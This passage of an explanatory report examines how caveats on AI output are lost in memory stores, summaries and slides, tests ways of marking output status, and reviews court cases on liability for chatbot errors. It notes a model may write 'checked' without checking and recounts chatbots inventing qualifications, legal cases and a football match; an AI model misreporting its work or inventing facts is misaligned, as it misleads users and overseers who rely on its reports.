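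A stored note can also go out of date. In one test in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a conversation included a passing remark that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. This was true at the time, but she later lost the role. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored the promotion as a plain fact. When the conversation mentioned that she had lost the role, both products updated the note, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no wrong decisions. When it didn't, the agent wrongly approved 69% of 16 access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

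The test was tiny, and Kwon designed it so that the agent could rely only on its memory. But the depot could easily have the same problem. If the brake parts arrive on time and nobody tells the assistant, its note about late deliveries won't change.

### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

A caveat may survive better if it has a labelled place of its own. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this with 60 claims on subjects including office projects, medicine and news. Each claim appeared in two forms with the same information, one with the caveat as an aside and the other with it on labelled lines. For the depot, the first form would be "The supplier will be late (per early figures; unconfirmed)". The second would put "SOURCE: early figures" and "CERTAINTY: unconfirmed" on separate lines below the claim.

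A model then had to compress the claim and seven unrelated notes into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harsher condition, which is roughly the space on a slide. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the claim was stated as established fact, stated with its uncertainty, or missing. Each form went through 360 trials per model.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
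| Uncertainty kept, labelled field | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Uncertainty kept, bracketed aside | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims that did better as fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better as asides | 2 | 8 |

The remaining claims tied. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction in advance and repeated the test on Haiku 4.5. The result, 28.6% against 13.1%, was almost the same as before.

Dropping a claim misleads fewer people than dropping only its caveat. With Haiku 4.5 and the 25-word limit, 11% of the labelled claims ended up as plain facts, compared with 28% of the asides. Among the claims that survived compression, the shares were 20% of the labelled claims (11 ÷ 55) and 57% of the asides (28 ÷ 49).

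Making the aside longer did not help. When Kwon padded it with an irrelevant sentence, so that it was longer than the labelled version, Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty only 0.8 points more often, which could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do worse with the padding, but appeared to do better under a second scoring method that used no AI model. Adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as labelling them.

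Labels worked badly when sources disagreed. If the early figures point to a delay but the supplier's website promises on-time delivery, a single "SOURCE" line has to cover both, which again reduces the disagreement to a clause.

This is promising evidence, but it comes from one independent researcher, who tested two models from one company under very heavy compression. Under lighter compression, the advantage was small. Claude models also did the judging, and Haiku judged its own results. Kwon hand-labelled 50 outputs and agreed with the judge on 86% of them, but no outside person did the same. An earlier version with only ten claims found no clear effect.

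Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for labels in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, though they studied who had made a claim, not how certain it was. In one of their cases, an assistant's suggestion is later mistaken for the user's decision, which is how a brainstormed idea could become a plan. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stored claim and a task that depended on it. The models should have acted only if the claim had come from the user.

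| How the memory recorded the source | Acted when they shouldn't have | Acted correctly when they should have |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| In the wording of the note | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| In a separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| In both | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Not at all, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |

The general warning had the same weakness as a disclaimer, because it reduced good and bad actions equally. The labels stopped most of the bad actions without reducing the good ones. But the researchers had made sure that every label was correct, and a label about permission probably gives a model a clearer rule than "unconfirmed" does.

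Another option is to keep the original words. In another test, Panthi and colleagues stored facts either as free text or as records that included the user's exact sentence. GLM-5.2 treated temporary and permanent-sounding facts almost alike when they were stored as free text, but with the records it again asked more often before acting on the temporary ones. The depot's assistant could store the chatbot's full sentence and its date beside the short note.

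### The person who acts may never have seen the caveat

Suppose a buyer at the depot sees the slide and orders the same brake parts from another firm. The first delivery then arrives on time, so the $2,000 spent on the second order is wasted. Phoning the supplier would have cost about $5 in staff time.

Someone who had read the original answer would have seen a real chance of on-time delivery and would probably have made the call to check. The buyer sees only "Supplier late", so the call seems a waste of time, even though the real risk is the same for both.

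This makes it harder to say who was careless. The chatbot's developer can point out that the answer was properly hedged. The manager who made the slide can reply that slides have to be short, and the buyer can say there was no warning to ignore. A study of people reading the original chat would miss the problem, because the buyer was not part of that chat.

The manager had the best chance to prevent the mistake, because they had the full sentence and controlled what went on the slide. Shortening it was reasonable, since a slide with every qualifier would be hard to read. If the manager had phoned the supplier and confirmed the delay, they should have removed "unconfirmed". Without that call, they could have written "Supplier may be late (unconfirmed)", which is only three words longer. But if an AI tool made the summary and the slide automatically, perhaps nobody at the depot read the original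 sentence.

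## How should a model mark the status of what it produces?

The chatbot's answer had no caveat, so nobody at the depot could have passed one on. Because the model writes the first version, its developer has the earliest chance to make unfinished work recognisable as unfinished. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents on how their models should behave. These cover honesty and uncertainty in some detail, but give little guidance on what to do when someone who asked for ideas starts acting on one. Researchers have tested several features that might help then, but one of the most popular, asking the user questions first, makes people check less.

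### What developers ask of their models

The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply in the same way to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. Claude is therefore not lying if it writes things it wouldn't endorse in a brainstorm or persuasive essay that a user asked for.

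This rule is sensible, because a model that could write only what it believed could never list ten rival causes of dizziness. But it relies on both sides understanding what the text is, and that understanding can lapse. The chatbot's list was honest when it was written, and Graham knew he had asked for possible causes, but by the time he cancelled his appointment he was treating the first one as a finding. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, which might well include a line about blood pressure tablets. Claude has to judge when that applies, usually without knowing what the user will do next.

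In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions were guidelines that a user could override, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Only the deployer could change a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". In October of that year, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty and helping users make informed decisions among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

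In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive and use judgement when those instructions don't cover a situation.

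The passage closest to Graham's problem is about people who might regret a choice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user about to send an angry email. The model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think, and it can raise these points. But it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

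An overlooked consequence caught Graham out, so this guidance could have helped him. The email is an easier case because the model can see that somebody is about to send it. After a brainstorm, the model often doesn't see what the user does next. The user may also want only ideas on Monday but want to act on one of them by Wednesday. A user who asks for ten short ideas with no caveats has expressed an intent too, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users can change. A brainstorm that is turning into a decision is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

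Models also fall short of the rules that do exist. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of how well its models followed the Spec, in which the score rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests predate the reorganisation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version either.

### Asking questions before answering

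The chatbot could have asked Graham what the list was for. If he had replied "to decide whether I need to see a doctor", it would have had good reason to put the dangerous causes first and ask about new medicines. Chatbots increasingly ask questions before they answer, mostly about the user's preferences.

In *Is That Clear?*, a study from November, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the people who answer them. Each of 180 people worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. The researchers had used language models to prepare the chatbot's answers in advance, each about 200 words long. One of the three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

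The researchers wrote two questions about preferences with GPT-5. Half the participants answered these first and then received an answer that followed their preferences. For example, someone who preferred to install the lock themselves got one that allowed this. In the faulty version, that lock arrived after two weeks, but it had to be installed within one.

| | No questions | After two questions |
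|---|---|---|
| Used the answer unchanged when it was correct | 61% | 76% |
| Used the answer unchanged when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones, so the questions made people more accepting but not noticeably better at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because people who had stated their preferences had less reason to ask for changes, and requests based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. But that can't explain why people also accepted more answers that broke a requirement they could see.

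The effect was concentrated in the parts of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted the chatbot's answer when the mistake was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons, which can't be separated in this experiment. People may feel that part of the task is settled once they have answered a question about it, and they may think the text was carefully considered when they see their own preference in it. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, although people who had answered questions felt less need to double-check.

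At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the specific problem, 90% when they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. Hearing the right answer may have coloured their memories. Still, a vague suspicion seems to have made almost no difference, which would help explain why general warnings do so little. A mark meant to raise doubt probably needs to point to something specific.

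None of this means that chatbots should stop asking. The researchers fixed the number of faulty answers, so the questions had no chance to prevent a mistake, which is the main reason for asking them. Suppose that without questions 20 of every 100 answers are faulty and people accept 39% of those, so 7.8 faulty answers get through. If questions raise acceptance to 52%, the same number gets through when 15 answers are faulty (15 × 0.52 = 7.8). Questions therefore reduce the number of faulty answers people accept if they prevent more than a quarter of the faults:

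1 − 0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.25

A question about new medicines could easily meet that standard for a list of causes of dizziness. Asking whether Graham prefers tablets or home remedies probably wouldn't, and it would make the list feel more as if someone wrote it for him.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a model asking users about their purpose. The question might remind people that they had asked only for ideas, or it might lull them, as a question about preferences does. Deployers in finance also have a legal reason to hesitate before asking it, since an answer that takes account of someone's circumstances looks more like a personal recommendation under the British and Australian tests.

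### Sources and explanations

A chatbot can show where a claim came from or explain why it gave an answer. The two look similar on screen but seem to affect people differently.

In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Yet *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that they clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

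The links helped even though most people didn't open them. Some of the benefit must have come from the minority who did, because the researchers had checked that the linked pages contained correct information. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked. That effect would be less dependable outside the laboratory, where a link may lead to a respectable page that is unrelated to the sentence it supposedly supports. Zheng and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment that the sources and explanations also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

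Warren and colleagues had 208 participants judge a fact-checking system built on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from 2024. For each of eight claims, the system gave a verdict, a percentage for its certainty and, for some participants, a written explanation. Two evidence documents were available in the same window to spare participants the inconvenience of clicking. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than deciding whether the claim was true. That choice is much closer to deciding whether a piece of work is finished.

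Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, regardless of whether the system was correct or certain. They used the evidence less often when they also had an explanation, but went back to it if the explanation seemed weak. The more participants trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the evidence. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had hidden the sources' names.

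These people had five minutes to judge a specific claim, so they were unusually well placed to read the evidence. Graham, who wanted a quick idea of what was wrong with him, might not have opened any documents. The two experiments do support putting the source beside the claim and keeping the explanation short enough that it doesn't replace the source.

A model's explanation of its answer may also not match what produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that a readable, persuasive explanation can still give people confidence they shouldn't have. If a chatbot had told Graham that it put dehydration first "because it is the most likely cause at your age", he could not have known whether his age had affected the ranking.

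### Describing where a model tends to fail

A source helps someone check one claim, and a description of a model's weaknesses can help them decide which claims to check. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions with people who were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. People might read, for example, that the system often went wrong on one type of image. Those who read the descriptions did better on some of the tasks, partly because they caught more of the AI's failures and partly because they followed it more where it was accurate.

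That second effect is unusual for a warning, and probably occurs because a description of weaknesses also implies where the system is strong.

A description of a model's weaknesses is much easier to write for a bird classifier than for a chatbot. The classifier does one job, so its developer can measure the error rate for each species. People ask a general chatbot about all kinds of subjects, and the developer may replace the model within months, after which the old description could lead people to check the wrong things. Some weaknesses change slowly. A chatbot generally has only the information the user has given it and what it has looked up, and without a search it may miss recent changes in the rules. A warning such as "I don't know what medicines you take" will stay true of a better model unless somebody gives it that information.

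### Making people commit to an answer first

Before chatbots were common, researchers tried to reduce overreliance by slowing people down, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions, in which people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to wait for its suggestion, or saw the suggestion only if they asked. The task was to replace an ingredient in a meal with a healthier one, and the suggestions came from a simulated AI. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw each suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

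Cognitive forcing might have suited Graham's list. Having to write down three guesses of his own would have made him think about what had changed in the past month, and he might have remembered the tablets.

Asking people to commit to a view first could also backfire. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, writing down their reasons entrenched some people's financial misconceptions. Someone who already wants to buy shares in a bus company may become more set on it if a chatbot first asks for his view. Buçinca's participants, by contrast, had no prior attachment to an ingredient. Committing first is therefore more promising when someone has a puzzling symptom than when they have an idea they already like.

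### When exploring turns into acting

Each of these features appears before or beside the output. A model can instead restate the output's status when the user starts to act on it. If Graham had asked the chatbot to write a message cancelling his appointment, it could have replied that the list gave only possible causes and left out side effects of medicines, which nobody had ruled out.

A chatbot would show fewer irrelevant reminders if it waited until the user seemed about to act. Suppose Graham asks for 100 brainstorms a year and acts on five of them. A reminder on every list would be irrelevant 95 times, and he would soon stop reading it. If the chatbot instead showed the reminder only when it detected that he was about to act, it might catch four of the five occasions and raise a false alarm on 5% of the other 95. Graham would then see about nine reminders a year, four of them relevant.

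| | Reminder on every list | Reminder when he seems about to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per year | 100 | about 9 |
| Share that are relevant | 5% | about 46% |
| Occasions missed | 0 | 1 |

These detection rates are invented, and no published experiment seems to have tried the idea with brainstorms. Zheng and colleagues propose something similar, a follow-up question that asks people to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. They stress that the question should make people re-evaluate the plan, because a checkbox would only collect another confirmation.

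A chatbot can detect the change only if the user mentions it. Graham could have cancelled by phone without telling the chatbot. An AI agent with access to his calendar or brokerage account could detect the change more easily because it would carry out the step itself. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already wants its models to check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection. The agent would also need a record that the idea came from a brainstorm, and stored notes often lose that detail unless they have a separate label for it.

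### A list of tax ideas, with and without its status

Suppose it is December, and Graham has $3,000 in savings and a few shares in the bus maker that have fallen since he bought them. He asks a chatbot for ways to lower his US federal income tax, and it gives him five:

1. Put more into your retirement plan at work.
2. Pay into an individual retirement account (IRA).
3. Sell the shares that have fallen.
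4. Claim the deduction for overtime pay.
5. Deduct the cost of your work uniform.

Nothing here shows which ideas the chatbot looked up or which suit him. A version with its status marked could open with a line on its purpose: "These are ideas to look into, not recommendations." A second line would say what the chatbot left out: "I haven't considered state taxes, your family or your medical costs, which could add other ideas." Each idea would then have its own row.

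| Idea | Checked against the tax authority's website | Not checked | Confirm before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan at work | Contributions can lower your taxable income | Whether your employer still accepts changes this year | Ask payroll for the deadline |
| IRA | Contributions may be deductible | Whether you will need the money soon | That you can leave it there until you are 59½ |
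| Sell the shares | Losses can offset gains and some other income | Whether you plan to buy them back | That you won't buy the same shares within 30 days of the sale |
| Overtime pay | A deduction exists for this year | How much of your extra pay is overtime | Ask payroll, because extra pay for late shifts doesn't count by itself |

Checking showed that most employees can't deduct a uniform on a federal return, so the uniform was removed. That was more useful than any label would have been.

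The IRA shows why the last column is there. If Graham pays in his $3,000 and qualifies for the deduction, then at a 12% tax rate he saves $360. A few months ago, though, he was asking his lender for a break from his mortgage payments. If he has to take the money out next year, he will owe income tax on it, which cancels the $360, and usually a further 10% for withdrawing early:

$360 − $360 − $300 = −$300

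So he would lose $300 by following an accurate item. Neither the word "possibly" nor a link to the rule about deductions would have protected him, because the problem lies in his circumstances, and only he knows whether he may need the money.

There is evidence for some parts of this label. The links in the second column resemble the sources that helped Kim and Vaughan's participants. Kwon's small tests suggest that giving each caveat a labelled place should help keep it in a summary. Zheng's participants seldom acted on a suspicion they couldn't pin down, which indirectly supports the specific instructions in the last column. The opening line about purpose and the column for what the chatbot didn't check are untested.

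Zheng and colleagues recommend similar cues that show which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They haven't tested these cues either, and they warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people look at it even less. The second column has the same risk, because Graham might see "checked" beside the IRA and read no further.

A false entry in that column would be worse than a blank one. A language model can write "checked" without having looked anything up, just as UC San Diego's drafts mentioned a doctor's edits before any doctor had made them. The chatbot's software could fill in the column more safely from its record of the pages the model opened, although those pages may not support the claim.

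A trial of the whole label would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant some unsuitable ideas in a list, give each person the list in plain form, with a disclaimer or with its status marked, and record what people chose to do. If each person made one decision, the trial would need about 390 people per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of the unsuitable ideas from 52% to 42%.

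### What marking costs

The marked list is well over 100 words longer than the plain one, which adds about half a minute of reading. The extra time is worthwhile when a mistake costs $300, but not when somebody wants ideas for a birthday present. If a model marked every output this way, people would learn to skip the marks. The length of the marks should therefore depend on what could go wrong, which the model has to estimate from what the user has told it.

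Annoyance is harder to deal with because user ratings mislead developers. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that protected them, and Zheng's participants were more satisfied with the chatbot whose faulty answers they accepted more often. A developer who chose features by user satisfaction would keep the questions about preferences and drop the forced commitment. That would be reasonable if the questions prevented enough mistakes, but satisfaction scores don't measure whether they do.

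A model also risks treating adults as though they couldn't be trusted with a list. Graham may know that he might need the $3,000 and decide to take the chance. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz sums up the company's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead. The marked list fits that position because it leaves four ideas open to Graham and doesn't hide the risky one. A chatbot that refused to mention IRAs to anyone with small savings would go against it.

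Excessive caution most hurts people who have nobody else to ask. "Consult a professional" is a small delay for someone with an accountant, but Graham doesn't have one. If $2,000 of his pay qualifies for the overtime deduction, the deduction saves him $240 at a 12% rate, and an adviser who charges $200 would take most of that. If he is only told to see an adviser, he might sensibly do nothing and lose the $240. The simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that most people would manage their money better by following a recent model's general advice than by carrying on as they are, so withholding such advice can do harm.

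The last column of the table is meant to avoid this by naming checks that are practical for Graham. His payroll office can answer two of the questions for free, and he can answer the other two himself. Medical questions are often harder to check. He could ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet in the box to find out whether his tablets cause dizziness, but he can't rule out internal bleeding at home, so the entry under "confirm before acting" should be to keep the appointment.

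## When do professionals and organisations answer for AI output they pass on?

When consultants, doctors or companies send out AI output under their own names, readers rely mainly on those names, and few know that a model wrote the first draft. Anyone who marks a claim "checked" is also asking readers to trust that check. Courts were handling cases about people who wrongly trusted what others told them long before chatbots, and their rules depend heavily on the purpose of the statement.

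### Words given for one purpose and used for another

Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964) arose from a credit reference. Hedley Byrne, an English advertising agency, wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay for a large campaign, so the agency's bank asked Heller, Easipower's bank. Heller replied, free of charge, that Easipower was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements", but added that the figures were larger than Heller usually saw. Easipower then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

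The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that people who give information or advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract. They owe it if they take on responsibility for what they say, and if they know or ought to know that the other person is relying on their skill. Heller still won because it had headed its letter "without responsibility". It had also hedged in its remark about the figures, but the disclaimer decided the case. So a disclaimer can protect the person who writes it even if it does little to change what the reader does, as experiments with chatbots suggest.

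Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that someone in Heller's position could say nothing, answer while making clear that they accept no responsibility, or simply answer. By simply answering, they accept some responsibility for taking care. He contrasted this with opinions people give on social occasions, when nobody expects the care of a professional reply. An idea that a colleague suggests in a brainstorm is close to a social remark, but it no longer is once it appears in a signed report.

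Caparo v Dickman (1990) arose after Caparo, a shareholder in Fidelity, used the company's audited accounts in deciding to buy more shares and then took over the company. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo later alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000 and that the auditors had been careless. The House of Lords held that, even if every allegation was true, the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the managers.

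Another of the judges, Lord Oliver, said that a duty would normally arise when the adviser knows what the advice is for, that it will reach a particular person or group, and that they are likely to act on it for that purpose without making their own enquiries. The last condition distinguishes a draft from a finished report, because a person who sends a draft expects somebody to make enquiries.

The American rule is similar. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law that many state courts follow, covers people who supply false information in their business or profession for others to use in business transactions. They are liable for financial loss if they were careless and the reliance was justified. But they are liable only to the limited group they meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide, and only for the kind of transaction they had in mind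 or a substantially similar one. A separate, broader rule covers physical injury from careless information.

### One AI-drafted report and two readers

Suppose the bus company that employs Graham pays a consultant to find out whether a second-hand electric bus can manage a 150-mile route in winter. The consultant gives a chatbot the manufacturer's test records and asks it to draft the report. The draft gives the range as 190 miles, which is the summer figure. The winter figure, 130 miles, is in the same records, but the consultant signs the report without opening them. The company buys ten buses and has to spend $60,000 hiring diesel buses until spring. It also puts the report on its website, where Graham reads it and, impressed by the range, buys more shares in the manufacturer. The shares fall, and he loses $400.

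*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal decision about an airline's chatbot, lists five things a claimant has to prove. English and American courts require much the same.

| Element | The bus company | Graham |
|---|---|---|
| The writer owed the reader a duty of care | Yes, since the consultant knew who would use the report and why | Probably not, since choosing buses is a different purpose from choosing shares |
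| The statement was untrue or misleading | Yes | Yes |
| The writer was careless | Very probably | Very probably |
| The reader's reliance was reasonable | Probably, since it had paid for an expert | Doubtful |
| The reliance caused a loss | $60,000 in hire costs | $400, if the range explains the fall |

Using a chatbot doesn't change any of the five. Carelessness depends on what the consultant did, and a competent consultant would have checked the most important number in the report against its source, whether a person or a chatbot had copied it out. If the manufacturer's own records had been wrong, with no sign of it, a consultant who checked the number against them would probably have a good defence, because a false statement is not always careless.

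If the consultant had sent the same text marked "draft, ranges not yet checked against the test records", the company would find it hard to show that it was reasonable to order ten buses relying on it. But if the consultant knew that the company had to place the order that afternoon and would use whatever it had, a court could well give more weight to the use both sides expected than to the label.

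English law also requires disclaimers of liability for carelessness to be reasonable. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender. His disclaimer didn't protect him from the buyer's claim, because he knew that buyers of such houses usually relied on the lender's valuation instead of getting their own survey.

Courts can also divide a loss. In Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton (2021), the UK Supreme Court held accountants liable for wrongly advising a lender that it could use a particular accounting method, because they had been paid to answer that question. The lender recovered only half of its loss because its own mismanagement had contributed to it. A court might likewise reduce the bus company's $60,000 if its engineers had seen the winter figure and said nothing.

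### Chatbots on a company's own website

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but received no refund. Air Canada's policy, on a page that the chatbot's answer linked to, did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

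Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is just part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

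The link to the correct policy didn't help either. The airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one page more than another, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Lawyers around the world now cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, although it is only a small-claims ruling. Hedley (2024), a legal scholar writing to a mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer and never named the legal claim, so the tribunal supplied it. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked or what care it had taken. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

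A German court has since examined the same defence much more thoroughly. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. Each of the chatbot's answers ended by offering an appointment. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued the company, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the organisation's favour on 12 May 2026.

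Aesthetify argued that the chatbot was autonomous, that an outside contractor had built it, and that it had learned only from website texts that made no false claims about qualifications. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical means by which the company talked to its customers. The company had enough control over it, since after receiving a complaint it stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* points out that on this reasoning the company itself made the false statement, rather than merely failing to prevent a third party from making it.

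The court found no basis for Aesthetify's further argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. It reasoned that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines err less than people, and that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would be unlikely to have installed one. However, most young investors in the FCA's research knew that AI can be wrong.

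Because the questions in this case were neutral, the court did not decide whether a company answers for a false reply that a user provoked with a slanted question. That matters a good deal for brainstorms. Graham's request for "the strongest reasons to buy this share", for example, was clearly slanted.

The Hamm case was about unfair competition, so nobody had to show that a patient had relied on the chatbot or lost money. The court banned the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for repeating them, and awarded €260 in costs for the warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice permitted.

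Other German courts have reached similar results in cases about false statements by AI systems. In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about a campaign group, as reported in Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. In May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on an AI summary shown above Google's search results. The summary linked two publishing companies to scams, apparently by confusing them with other firms. None of the pages it cited made that connection.

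Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't free its maker from liability. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate for people who read no further. It added that the summary would lose much of its point if everyone had to check every link. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

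No US court seemed to have decided a comparable case by June, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California's statute AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", though the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault.

DLA Piper reads slightly too much into two cases when it suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, that is, however careful they were. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, though it inferred this from little more than the chatbot's wrong answer. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop. A company that had tested its chatbot on obvious questions and kept the records would have a better argument than Air Canada,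 at least against a claim for damages.

### Drafts issued as finished work

A website chatbot answers before anyone at the company can read the reply. Organisations have less excuse when their staff could have read an AI-generated document before sending it.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. The review cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. The findings and recommendations may still stand, as the government department maintained, but a reader who had found one invented source would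 have good reason to doubt the rest.

The same month, two US federal judges withdrew orders. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit with quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. In October the judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law student working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone onto the public record before their usual checks.

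These courts had a review procedure but issued the drafts without following it. Both judges corrected the record and tightened their procedures. A party who lost money because of a faulty order generally couldn't have sued the judge for damages, since judges are immune from such claims over their rulings, and would have had to seek a correction or appeal.

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group intelligence about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the group barred them from a match at Aston Villa. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of parliament that the force hadn't used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this and wrote that the false match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The home secretary said she had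 lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

The invented match was only one of several faults in the police evidence, so neither the loss of his job nor the supporters' ban can be attributed to Copilot alone. But the case shows how the status of an unchecked claim changes as it moves up an organisation. By the time the claim reached the safety group, it had become police intelligence, and the members had no way of knowing that it needed checking.

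In all of these cases, the person or organisation named on the document was held responsible for it, and the person who typed the request was usually not publicly identified. The consequences ranged from the loss of part of a fee, to a public letter, to the end of a career, but none compensated anyone who had acted on the false text.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers face the most developed rules, because a court can punish them directly. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every filing, and anyone who presents one certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), one lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, which made up six cases, and a colleague signed the brief without reading any of them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He saw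 nothing wrong with using AI for help, but objected that they had not checked the cases and had stood by them after the other side questioned them.

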